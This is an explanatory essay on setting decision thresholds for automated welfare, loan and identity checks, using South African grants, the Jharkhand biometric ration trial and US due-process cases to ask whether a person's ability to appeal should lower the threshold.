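# Should AI Decision Thresholds Account for a Person's Ability to Appeal?

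## Thresholds, wrong refusals and the chance of correction

Public agencies, banks and identity services use statistical models to help decide who qualifies for a benefit or a loan, and whether people are who they say they are. The model gives each applicant a score, and the organisation refuses anyone who scores below a chosen threshold. Some of the people it refuses should have passed. An appeal, a complaint or a helpful official can correct the mistake, but not everyone can use these routes. Whether the threshold should account for that difference is partly a statistical question and partly one of equal treatment.

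Two hypothetical applicants, Ruth and Daniel, both qualify for a monthly cash grant. The agency's model estimates a 70% chance that each qualifies, but the agency requires 80%, so it refuses both. Ruth has a phone, a caseworker and some savings. Her caseworker notices that the agency counted a one-off loan as income, Ruth sends in bank statements, and her grant starts two months late. Daniel's file contains the same error, but he has no phone, caseworker or savings, and the appeal form is online, so his refusal is final. Should the agency have considered applicants' ability to appeal when it set its threshold?

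Ruth's phone and caseworker raise the chance that the agency reverses its mistake. Her savings don't affect that chance, but they pay the rent for two months. The correction rate and the appeal burden are therefore separate quantities. The correction rate (written r) is the share of wrong refusals that the organisation eventually reverses. The appeal burden is the time, money and travel a person needs to get a reversal, and the delay before it comes.

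South Africa has run a system close to this example on a national scale. Its Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people without income. Regulations of April 2022 restricted applications to the internet, and the social security agency checked applicants' bank accounts automatically. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that one income test was whether any deposit had reached the account, so a temporary loan or money held for somebody else could count against the applicant. Applicants could also appeal only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that the target group contained 18.3 million people. The gap between recipients and the target group includes people who never applied, so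 it doesn't measure wrong refusals. In January 2025 the High Court declared the regulations behind the automated bank checks unconstitutional, and the government appealed. People in richer countries can also have difficulty using online systems. In *The automated gatekeepers of CT’s safety net*, an opinion piece about Connecticut, Scott (2026) points out that digital access requires a working phone, data, language access, digital literacy and time.

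### From score to decision

A score is easiest to use when it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of applicants scored at 0.7 qualify. Ruth and Daniel are among that 70%. The other 30% have the same score, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalise how a decision can differ from the truth. Let *y* be the truth about a person (1 if they qualify, 0 if not), *p(x)* the real probability that someone with features *x* qualifies, and τ the threshold. The ideal decision equals *y*. The best decision available from the features is to approve when *p(x)* > τ. The organisation actually approves when its model's *estimate* of *p*, calculated from the features *on file*, exceeds τ. A wrong refusal can therefore arise because the features do not determine whether the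 person qualifies, because the model's estimate is wrong, or because the file is wrong, as it was for Ruth's loan. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of τ as an ethical decision about how much error to accept, which the organisation must make itself however much data it has.

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 applicants are eligible. A calibrated model scores 400 of the 1,000 at 0.9, 200 at 0.7, 100 at 0.5, 100 at 0.3 and 200 at 0.1.

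| Of 1,000 applicants | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible and approved | 360 | 500 |
| Eligible and refused (wrong refusals) | 240 | 100 |
| Ineligible and approved (wrong approvals) | 40 | 100 |
| Ineligible and refused | 360 | 300 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 changes the outcome only for the 200 people scored at 0.7. Of these, 140 are eligible and 60 are not, so the agency makes 140 fewer wrong refusals and 60 more wrong approvals. Lowering it to 0.4 would also approve the people scored at 0.5, half of whom are eligible. Below that, the trade-off gets steadily worse. Of the next hundred applicants, 30 are eligible and 70 are not. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better model or better data.

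The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Standard learning methods in effect use a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad, though they seldom are. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the formula for setting a threshold from the harm each error does, and observed that it can be rational to act against the more probable answer. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. An agency with a threshold of 0.8 does the same when it turns down people who probably qualify. The harms need not be financial, but the calculation must include them explicitly, and teams that hand the decision to a language model can't assume it will weigh them properly. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that base models fail at two-way decisions in which one error is worse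 than the other, even though this setting is deliberately simple.

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals also harm different parties. The agency's accounts show the loss from a wrong approval, but only the person refused feels the effect of a wrong refusal that nobody appeals. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that lopsided error rates can be justified, as when criminal courts go to great lengths to avoid convicting the innocent, but warns that whoever deploys a model may prefer the error that falls on others. Its example is a lender so keen to avoid defaults that it turns away many people who would have repaid. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) makes the related point that the design of a benefit system determines whether the state or the claimant pays for a mistake. Switching off one badly designed system took nine years of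 litigation, a state Supreme Court decision and a $20 million settlement.

### Qualifying, and proving who you are

An eligibility decision settles whether a person meets the rules for a benefit, while a verification decision settles whether the person is who they claim to be. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes verification as confirming that the applicant is the genuine owner of the evidence presented. An earlier edition barred services from using identity checks to determine entitlement, and Kantara Initiative (2020), which assesses identity services, included that rule in its checklist.

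The distinction matters for correction because the remedies differ. A dispute over eligibility depends on documents about income or household and may need judgement. Someone whose fingerprint fails to match needs another way to prove who they are, or a member of staff who can override the machine. Verification can also fail repeatedly for someone whose eligibility nobody doubts, as with the fingerprint checks for food rations that economists studied in a trial in Jharkhand, India. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* requires identity services to provide redress for failed checks, make it easy to find and use, and assess whether it resolves people's problems. A service that measured how often redress resolved those problems would have most of what it needs to estimate a correction rate.

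### The trouble with "false positive"

A false positive is a case in which a model wrongly detects the trait it was built to detect, and whether the error helps or harms the person depends on that trait. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) aims to identify poor households in Indonesia, so its false positives are households that are selected even though they are not poor. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to detect fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a request as positive when the model predicts a high risk, so a false positive is an honest claimant under suspicion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 738* records that another DWP algorithm wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims, which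 are also false positives in this harmful sense.

Even a single text can switch between the two meanings. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that selects priority candidates for welfare support. A positive would ordinarily be someone chosen for help, but the paper then discusses false positives as a harm to vulnerable groups.

The terms "wrong refusal" and "wrong approval" avoid the problem, whatever the model is looking for. A wrong refusal turns down an eligible or genuine person, and a wrong approval accepts an ineligible person or an impostor. Economists call these exclusion and inclusion errors, and usually report them as rates with different denominators. In the Indonesian paper, the exclusion error is wrong refusals divided by all eligible households, and the inclusion error is wrong approvals divided by all approved households.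 In the table above, a threshold of 0.8 gives an exclusion error of 40% (240 of 600) and an inclusion error of 10% (40 of 400). At 0.6, both are about 17%.

Fraud scores run the other way, so a high score counts against the applicant. Subtracting the probability of fraud from one does not give the probability of eligibility, because an honest person may not qualify. At DWP, a member of staff reviews every request that the model marks as high risk, so a mistaken flag leads to a wrong refusal only if the reviewer also errs. The flagged requests that staff approve are delayed by a median of one day compared with unflagged ones. According to DWP's public record of the tool, a claimant who is refused can appeal in the ordinary way or ask for another advance.

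### Two senses of recourse

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on, such as income but not age. The machine-learning literature mostly uses the word in this sense, rather than to mean an appeal. For a person with features *x*, the paper's method searches for the feasible action *a* that minimises cost(*a*; *x*), subject to the model approving *x* + *a*. It produces a list of options. In a made-up example, an applicant rejected for credit could reduce their credit cards from five to three, cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. If no feasible action would work, the method proves that too. Recourse also depends on the decision threshold, since a model may give everyone a feasible way to get approved at 50%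 but leave some people without one at 80%.

None of this helps Daniel, who already qualifies and has nothing to change. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, algorithmic recourse assumes that the decision was right, while contestability assumes that it may have been wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as aimed at a future decision and contestability as aimed at a past one. They define contestability by the information a person needs to demand a reversal. This definition does not cover everything Daniel lacks, because a person can know exactly what the agency got wrong and still have no way to tell the agency.

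Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, use "recourse" more broadly, to mean the ability to get unfavourable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies reversed. They care about it because a refusal usually blocks more than one thing. For example, someone who cannot get a loan cannot buy the car they need to get to the job that would support their family. "Recourse" on its own is best kept for the practical ability to get a wrong decision corrected, and "algorithmic recourse" for the technical idea of Ustun and colleagues.

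### Three versions of the proposal

Under the proposal, an organisation treats a wrong refusal as a more serious error when it is less likely to be corrected, and lowers the threshold accordingly. The proposal has three versions, which differ in whose chance of correction the organisation counts.

**The whole system.** The agency estimates one correction rate for everybody and sets one threshold. If appeals reverse half of all wrong refusals, it can set a stricter threshold than if they reverse a tenth. Ruth and Daniel face the same threshold, whatever their personal circumstances. But the average rate may not describe anyone. If appeals correct 90% of wrong refusals for people in Ruth's position and 10% for people in Daniel's, and there are equal numbers of each, the agency would use a rate of 50%, which is wrong for both groups.

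An agency could set separate thresholds by type of case, such as the ground for refusal or the office handling it. A bank deposit that one statement can explain would have a different threshold from a failed fingerprint in a shop where staff cannot override the result. The mathematics is not much harder. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) studies thresholds that differ by group and shows that the total loss splits into one part for each group, so a decision-maker can optimise each threshold separately. The best threshold depends on the costs and on how the score relates to the outcome within the group, but not on how common each score is, so an agency would not have to recalculate its thresholds from scratch every time the mix of applicants shifted. It would have to watch for types of case that act as proxies for poverty or language.

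The agency estimates each applicant's own chance of correction. Fraud detection has long used costs that vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount of that payment. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, first tunes a cut-off to one fixed set of costs and then to costs that depend on the size of each transaction. A transaction's size is on record, but a person's chance of winning an appeal is not, so the agency would have to estimate it. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, says the same of domains where both the costs and the probabilities are unknown.

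The personal version is attractive because it can prevent most of the wrong refusals that appeals leave uncorrected, with fewer wrong approvals than approving everyone. Suppose half of the 200 applicants scored at 0.7 are placed like Ruth and half like Daniel, with 70 eligible people in each half. If the agency refuses all 200, it makes 140 wrong refusals, and 70 remain after appeals, 7 among people like Ruth and 63 among people like Daniel. If it approves all 200, no wrong refusals remain, but it makes 60 wrong approvals. If it approves only the people placed like Daniel, 7 wrong refusals remain and it makes 30 wrong approvals. It then avoids nine-tenths as many lasting wrong refusals as it would by approving everyone, with half the wrong approvals, assuming that appeals never let an ineligible person through and that the agency can tell the two halves apart.

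It also means refusing Ruth, who has the same score as Daniel and is just as eligible, because she can cope with an appeal. The 63 people like Ruth who win their appeals still bear the burden of making them. An applicant who learned how the rule worked would have good reason not to mention the caseworker.

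## Where wrong refusals arise: biometric checks in Indian welfare

Lowering a threshold helps only the people whose score caused their refusal. Many wrong refusals have other causes, such as a missing record, and an organisation that adjusts its threshold without knowing the causes may change very little. The Indian state of Jharkhand provides unusually good evidence on this because it introduced a fingerprint check for food rations in randomly chosen areas first, while economists surveyed households both there and in the remaining areas.

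### From ration card to fingerprint

India's national identity system, Aadhaar, gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. By June 2019 the government had issued 1.24 billion numbers, and it uses them in hundreds of schemes. The largest is the Public Distribution System, which sells subsidised food. A household with a ration card can buy 5 kg of grain per member each month from an assigned shop, 80–90% below the market price.

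Licensed dealers run the shops, and the low price gives them a reason to sell the grain elsewhere. A dealer can claim grain for households that don't exist, known as ghosts, or give real households less than they are due. A fingerprint check can expose the ghosts. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) point out in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs* that it does much less to prevent short rations, because a dealer can scan a customer's finger and still keep part of the grain.

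*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes the procedure that Jharkhand began to introduce in August 2016. Before the reform, any member named on the ration card could collect the ration by showing it, and neighbours sometimes went instead. Under the new procedure, at least one member of the household needed an Aadhaar number, and the household had to link that number to its ration card at a special camp or a government office, a step officials call seeding. At the shop, the dealer entered the card number and the machine listed the members with linked numbers. The dealer selected the person present, who put a finger on the scanner, and the machine checked the print against the central database. After three failures, the customer could ask for a one-time password by text message.

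A genuine household could fail at any of these steps, and the strictness of the fingerprint match affects only some of them.

| What the household needs | Who goes without | Would a looser fingerprint match help? |
|---|---|---|
| An Aadhaar number for at least one member | Households in which nobody has enrolled | No |
| A link between that number and the ration card | Households that haven't completed the linking | No |
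| A fingerprint that matches | People with worn or rough fingerprints | Yes |
| Failing that, a phone to receive the password | People with no phone, or with an old number on record | Yes, if the fingerprint then matches |
| Grain in the shop and a dealer who hands it over | Customers of a dealer who has run out or keeps some back | No |

### The Jharkhand trial

Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the machines. The government sent them to 87 sub-districts from August 2016 and to the other 45 in April and May 2017. The sample represents an area with 15.1 million ration beneficiaries. The researchers surveyed the same 3,840 households once before the machines arrived and three times afterwards, and compared what households had received with official records of the grain sent to shops. Their main comparison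 covers January to March 2017, when 91% of households in the early areas said their shop was using the check, against 6% in the late areas.

The late areas show how the system worked without the check. About 20% of the value of the food never reached households. In a typical month 15% of households received nothing, but at most 3% of the households on the list were ghosts. Almost all the real households that never collected their rations had tried and failed or had not expected to succeed. Jharkhand was therefore checking for ghosts when most of the households that received nothing were real.

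On average, the government sent slightly more grain than before the check, households received about the same value, and leakage (the gap between the two) did not fall. The monthly cost of collecting rations, including time and fares, rose by 17%, from Rs 41 to Rs 48. Wasted trips to the shop doubled to about one per household every four months.

The share of households that received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that this amounted to nearly 300,000 people across the areas that introduced the machines early, including districts outside the trial. The estimate is imprecise (p < 0.1) and would be weak evidence by itself.

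The evidence is stronger for the 23% of households whose cards had no link to an Aadhaar number at the start. The value they received fell by Rs 49 a month, or about 11%, and their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points. Linked households saw no significant change. Ten points across 23% of households is 2.3 points overall, nearly all of the overall increase. The unlinked households were also poorer and less educated than the rest, a common pattern when governments add administrative hurdles.

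Some households probably lost much more than the 11% average. In the early areas, the share of cards with a link rose from 76.5% in May 2016 to 94.5% that October. Most households that began without a link therefore had one by the time the researchers measured the losses, and those that still had none probably lost the most.

Jharkhand introduced the check quickly, and exclusion may be lower once a system is established. The *State of Aadhaar* survey of 2019, which covered most of India, found that Aadhaar problems excluded 1.5% of people from food rations and other problems excluded 3.2%. Muralidharan and colleagues observe that even a 2% exclusion rate affects more than 20 million people in a country of India's size.

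### Passwords and overrides

The one-time password was meant for people whose fingerprints failed. To use it, they needed a working phone whose number was correctly recorded with Aadhaar, and few ration customers had one. Rural Jharkhand had 40 phone connections per 100 people in October 2017, the lowest among India's 19 major states.

The password could not help a household where nobody had a linked number, because the machine listed only members with linked numbers. The dealer had nobody to select, so the customer never reached the scanner. In a 2017 survey of 890 Jharkhand households, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues found that 7% had no member with an Aadhaar number. These were mostly small households, such as elderly couples and widows living alone.

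The state had not given staff an effective override that would have let them serve these people manually. A formal complaints procedure existed, but people rarely used it and generally thought it ineffective. Fixing the underlying problem could also be hard. One widow in Bihar, a neighbouring state, lost her Aadhaar card and could not easily recover the number, because most procedures required a registered phone number or email address and she had neither.

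Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, had already tried a different approach between 2010 and 2012, when it introduced biometric "Smartcards" for pensions and for wages from a public works programme. The same three economists randomised the order of the roll-out across eight districts with about 20 million rural residents. Leakage from the works programme fell by 41%, and workers' weekly earnings from it rose by 24%. Workers also spent less time collecting their pay. The economists found no evidence that the cards excluded anybody.

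The state never made the cards compulsory during this period. People who had not enrolled received their money through a manual procedure. If somebody's card or fingerprint failed, staff could take fingerprints on paper, or a trusted local official could confirm the payment. Two years into the programme, fewer than half of all payments used the biometric check.

The trials can't establish that the overrides account for the whole difference between the two states. Andhra Pradesh also moved slowly, having piloted the cards for four years in other districts, and it opened new payment points in villages. It paid benefits in cash, while Jharkhand distributed grain. Muralidharan and colleagues think the main difference was political. Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service for recipients, while Jharkhand set out to save money, and the generosity of the overrides followed from those priorities.

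Overrides also leave room for fraud. In Andhra Pradesh, leakage fell only among people who had enrolled for a card, so payments through the manual procedure remained as open to theft as before. For an agency that wants both low exclusion and low fraud, it matters who can authorise an exception. A village official who confirms a customer's identity has less to gain from a false claim than the dealer who would keep the grain.

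### Deleted ration cards

A household that had not linked its ration card to Aadhaar could also lose the card altogether. In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that all unlinked cards would become void on 5 April. The state said it was removing fake cards and "ghost beneficiaries" to stop theft, and in September it listed the cancellations among its achievements. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi collected the government's figures for the number of cards cancelled, which ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

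In the ten districts of the trial, officials deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, or 6% of all cards. That was three times the proportion they had deleted in the previous two years. They deleted 36% of unlinked cards and 2% of linked ones. Muralidharan and colleagues checked whether the households behind the 213 deleted cards in their sample existed. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, 26 of those cards were fake and the other 187, or 88%, belonged to real households.

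Cards without a link were more likely to belong to ghosts, but there were so few ghosts on the list that a rule based on links was bound to cancel mostly real people's cards. The 88% figure shows that the households existed, but not that they qualified. Drèze and colleagues accept that some may not have been eligible. They expect this to be a small minority, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify and the cancellations had little to do with eligibility.

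Drèze and colleagues also say that nobody told the cardholders about the cancellation or gave them a reason, and that the state had still not released the list of cancelled cards in September 2020. Many cardholders would have discovered the cancellation only at the shop, and they could not challenge it until they knew about it. Santoshi Kumari's family was among those who lost their card. She died in September 2017, aged 11, after going hungry for a long time, according to Drèze and colleagues. The government attributed her death to malaria, though the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the card because the family had not linked it to Aadhaar.

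By May 2018, 99.8% of cards in the early areas had a link. Some of the increase probably came from the deletions, since removing an unlinked card also raises the percentage. A team that used this increase to estimate how many households had solved their problem would overestimate the correction rate.

### Reconciliation, and the argument about it

In July 2017, when nearly every shop had a machine, Jharkhand began using the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. Until then, it had sent the full monthly amount regardless of sales. Under the new policy, called reconciliation, it subtracted the grain the dealer should still have had in stock. A dealer who normally received 100 kg and recorded sales of 70 kg in July would get only 70 kg in August.

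The state also applied the policy retroactively, from the day each shop first used its machine. By the end of June, the records for an average shop in the early areas showed 7,715 kg of undistributed grain, roughly a month's supply. Many dealers no longer had this grain because they had sold it or it had spoiled. In the first month, the value of rice and wheat that the government sent to these areas fell by 37%. Households bore about a third of the reduction, and the rest came from reduced leakage. Over the policy's four months, households bore about half.

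Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.2 and 1.7 million additional people received nothing in July, several times the number excluded by the fingerprint check alone. Even people with a linked card and a matching fingerprint could be left without rations. Because the state introduced reconciliation everywhere at once, the estimate compares the months before and after the change. Supplies of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the policy didn't cover, did not fall similarly.

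Reconciliation also discouraged dealers from making exceptions. Drèze and colleagues describe a widow, Olasi, whose fingerprints the machine cannot read, perhaps because they are too rough. Before reconciliation, the dealer gave her rice anyway, since the dealer wasn't paying for it. Once the state replaced only the grain the machine had recorded, the dealer had a reason to send her away. Her case is only an illustration, but it shows how a rule aimed at dealers can remove an unofficial override that kept some people fed.

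The two groups of economists agree about the fingerprint check but disagree about whether reconciliation was a gain. Drèze and colleagues had earlier described the check's effect as "pain without gain", and the trial supported that description.

Drèze and colleagues describe the compulsory check, the cancelled cards and the attempt at reconciliation as three successive disasters for Jharkhand. They regard the fall in leakage as a brief recovery of grain that dealers had already diverted, with much of the loss passed on to the poor, and they note that most of the effect had gone within three months. They also object that Muralidharan and colleagues presented the result to the public as though it came from the randomised trial. They argue that smartcards would be a simpler way to keep reliable sales records than online fingerprint checks, and would probably work better.

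In their reply, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar concede that they should have separated the randomised results from the rest, but they stand by the finding. Supplies and leakage fell suddenly in July 2017 for the goods the policy covered and not for others. They fell further in the areas that the researchers had randomly chosen to receive machines early. Dealers in those areas had also expected the usual bribe for a shop licence to drop by 72%, which suggests that they foresaw less opportunity to steal. The researchers attribute the harm to households mainly to charging dealers for old stock. They calculate that reconciliation that didn't count old stock would have cut leakage by about three-quarters without reducing what households received.

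Drèze and colleagues had already called that calculation very speculative. In their closing comment, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze, Khera and Somanchi (2020) say they had mainly questioned whether the study showed any lasting reduction in leakage. They add that their opponents remain cheerful about new uses of Aadhaar despite having no clear solution to exclusion.

There is good evidence that leakage fell in July 2017. It is unclear whether it would have stayed down, because the state suspended the policy after four months and did not resume it until August 2018, after the surveys had ended. The clean-slate estimate may be right, but nobody has tested it in the field. Both groups agree, however, that the fingerprint check, the cancellations and reconciliation all deprived genuine households of food.

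### What a different match threshold would have changed

In a fingerprint check, the score measures how similar two prints are. Lowering the threshold rejects fewer genuine people (false non-matches) but accepts more impostors (false matches). A household without a link never gets a similarity score, so changing the threshold can't help it.

About 15% of shops in Jharkhand had offline machines, which stored the customer's fingerprint without checking it during the sale. If failed matches had caused most of the exclusion, customers of these shops should have fared better than customers of shops with online machines. Muralidharan and colleagues found no such difference, but this evidence is weaker than the main trial because they had not assigned the types of machine at random. The smaller survey by Drèze and colleagues did find that people in villages with online machines made more trips,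 1.5 a month compared with 1.1 in offline villages, though it is unclear whether the difference was statistically significant.

Failed biometric matches are common. In a survey in Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of welfare recipients passed on the first attempt, but about 96% passed within four. Of the people refused rations because of a failed check, 70% had to return the next day, sometimes with another family member. A better scanner or a lower match threshold could spare many people that trouble. For most people who fail a check, the harm is lost time, but a few never pass.

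A second attempt often corrects a failed fingerprint match, while a missing link can keep a household from its food for months. An agency that combined the two problems into one correction rate could easily choose the wrong remedy. Suppose it found that few wrong refusals were ever corrected and lowered its fingerprint threshold to compensate. If most of the uncorrected cases were missing links, the agency would accept more impostors and the excluded households would still get nothing.

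The first step is to count wrong refusals by cause. The machine's records are a poor guide because they leave out people who have given up going to the shop. They can also show more grain sold than customers received. After reconciliation began, households in Jharkhand reported receiving less grain than the records showed. Customers had some reason to go along with this, since a larger recorded sale meant the shop would get more grain the following month. The researchers found out how many people were missing out only by visiting households and comparing their answers with the official figures.

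In their 2022 review, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend changes that address these causes. Shops should be able to verify people offline when the online check fails. For customers who always use the same shop, one online check a year may be enough to confirm that they exist. Before deleting a card, officials should ideally visit the household and confirm that the card, once linked, has gone unused for at least 12 consecutive months. Muralidharan and colleagues also suggest phoning thousands of recipients a day to ask whether they are getting their benefits, a method that improved the service when the researchers tried it in the state of Telangana.

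### Current rules

India's Supreme Court ruled in September 2018 that governments may require Aadhaar for welfare benefits, but it exempted children and told governments to provide overrides so that the requirement would not exclude people. Practice varies by scheme. At the government's *anganwadi* centres, which provide food and care for young children and mothers, the rules in force in 2021 required staff to help people without an Aadhaar card get one and to accept another identity document in the meantime. A similar rule could have helped Jharkhand's unlinked households, but it wouldn't have helped Olasi, whose problem was her fingerprints.

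The newest requirement, in force since 1 October 2026, is that households complete a biometric Aadhaar check before they can buy cooking gas cylinders at the subsidised price. According to the news agency report *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (IANS, 2026), the government introduced the check to remove duplicate and ineligible connections and to stop businesses from using subsidised household gas. Customers can complete the check at a distributor's showroom, on a gas company's app, or at home when the cylinder arrives.

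The case for checking identity is stronger for the gas subsidy than it was for Jharkhand's ration shops. When the government began paying the subsidy into Aadhaar-linked bank accounts, household gas purchases fell by 11–14%, mostly among the largest buyers, which suggests that many household gas accounts had been fronts for commercial users. The study that found this drop had no matching survey of households, so it could not rule out that some genuine customers lost out too.

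The design also avoids some of Jharkhand's mistakes. Customers need to pass only once, so those with worn fingerprints don't risk being refused at every purchase. Those who opt out can still buy gas at the market price, in 5 kg or 10 kg cylinders if these are available locally, but they must register their choice through an app, a website, an automated phone line or a similar channel. They also lose the subsidy, which in September was worth about Rs 210 on a standard 14.2 kg cylinder, a serious loss for a poor family. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary the system remains.

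About 90% of customers had completed the check by 19 September, leaving around 30 million who had not. Some of those connections will be duplicates, and some customers will have decided against the check. Others will be genuine households that tried and failed or never heard about the rule, but the completion rate doesn't show how many. These households will pay the same price as people who chose not to be checked, unless the gas companies offer them an override.

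## What a person needs to overturn a wrong decision

A person who wrongly loses a gas subsidy or is wrongly refused a grant has to learn of the decision, understand it, obtain evidence, file a challenge in time, reach an official with the power to reverse it, persuade them to act, and then receive the benefit. If any step fails, the person goes without the benefit.

### Where corrections fail

Some people are never told about the decision. Jharkhand's cardholders mostly found out at the ration shop. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that the AI Now Institute, a research group, found US state governments that failed to notify people of decisions made with algorithms, explain those decisions adequately or tell people how to appeal. People may also learn the outcome without learning that a model contributed to it. A 2024 federal memorandum instructed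 US agencies to notify people when they used AI in this way and to offer an appeal. Its April 2025 replacement dropped the notice requirement but still told agencies to offer an appeal.

A person may be unable to enforce even a written promise of notice. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency internally from a right that the affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it creates no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified can't demand notice.

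A person who knows about the decision may not understand it well enough to dispute it. If a letter gives only "income above the limit" as the reason, the person can't tell that the agency counted a loan as income. Schoolteachers in Houston had this problem with a statistical system that rated their performance. Several lost their jobs because of its ratings, but the company behind it kept its code and methods as trade secrets. A federal court agreed in 2017 that the teachers had no meaningful way to challenge the result (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Designing for Contestation*).

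A person often needs evidence that someone else holds. Daniel might need a statement from his bank and a letter from the friend who lent him the money. The widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card also needed evidence that others held.

Filing an appeal takes time, money and some confidence that it will help. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about the removal of their posts. Of these, 245 had not appealed, and some said they didn't know how or expected no reply. Losing a welfare grant is far more serious than losing a post, but claimants have the same reasons to give up and usually have less help.

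The reviewer must also be able to change the result. Ration dealers in Jharkhand could see that a customer was genuine but had no authorised way to serve her. An agency that reruns the same model on the same file will get the same answer. The reviewer's power also depends on the type of review. In Australia, an official or tribunal conducting a "merits review" looks at the facts again and can make a fresh decision, while a court can usually only find the process unlawful and send the case back to the original decision-maker.

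Winning an appeal is not enough if the agency doesn't correct its records. If it pays Ruth for the missing months but still lists the loan as income, the next automatic check will stop her grant again.

The correction rate is the product of the success rates at all six steps. Suppose 90% of the wrongly refused people who reach each step get through it. Then 0.9⁶, or 53%, get their benefit. If only 30% file in time, the figure drops to 18%, and a flawless hearing would raise it only to 20%. An agency that spends money on better hearings will correct few extra mistakes if most people drop out earlier.

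### Goldberg, Mathews and the price of a hearing

US constitutional law has dealt mainly with one part of this sequence, whether the hearing must come before the money stops. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City could end a family's welfare payments after seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, and offered a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the hearing had to come first. The city had to give its reasons in advance and provide an impartial decision-maker who would explain the result. Recipients had to be allowed to speak, present evidence and question witnesses against them. They could bring a lawyer, though the city didn't have to pay for one.

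The Court reasoned that an eligible recipient might lose "the very means by which to live" while waiting, and that people who are busy finding food and rent are less able to fight a bureaucracy. A wrong refusal can therefore leave a person less able to get it corrected. Justice Black warned in dissent that officials who could not easily stop payments would investigate new applicants exhaustively before paying them anything. His warning bears directly on the threshold, because a safeguard against wrongly stopping payments may lead an agency to wrongly refuse more new applicants.

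*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same protection, although many lower courts have held that they do. As new applicants, Ruth and Daniel would have a less certain claim to it than an existing recipient.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before the payments stopped and have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The Court found this sufficient after weighing three factors:

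1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the Court expected the average recipient to suffer less from losing them than a welfare family would. It also thought officials could judge medical reports on paper more reliably than the disputes over personal honesty that often arise in welfare cases. It acknowledged that recipients might wait more than a year for the final decision. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that, while Eldridge waited, his family lost their home to foreclosure and slept in one bed after creditors took the furniture.

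The three factors resemble an expected-cost calculation. Let *q₀* be the chance of a wrong stoppage under the existing procedure and *q₁* the chance with an extra safeguard. Let *H* be the harm that a wrong stoppage does and *C* the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worthwhile if

(*q₀* − *q₁*) × *H* > *C*.

Suppose that an earlier hearing costs $240 per case, including continued payments to ineligible people, and reduces wrong stoppages from 10% to 2%. The hearing is worthwhile if a wrong stoppage does more than $3,000 of harm. Someone with savings who later receives back pay may lose much less, while a family that loses its home may suffer much more harm. The same formula can therefore favour an earlier hearing for welfare and a later one for disability benefits.

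The Court put no figures into its test. A judge applying *Mathews* considers whether to require more procedure and leaves the agency's decision rule alone, whereas the threshold proposal has the agency change how readily it refuses people, given the existing appeal procedure. An agency could therefore pass the *Mathews* test and still turn down everyone below 80%.

The *Mathews* Court also wanted procedures to reflect the risk of error in typical cases, not in rare exceptions. That reasoning fits an agency that uses one correction rate for everybody, but it doesn't support estimating Daniel's personal chance of winning an appeal.

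Both calculations leave out some of the value of a hearing. Research on procedural justice has found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities give them reasons they can understand (Abiri, 2026, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*). People governed by a system that nobody can question may not see it as legitimate, even if it is accurate.

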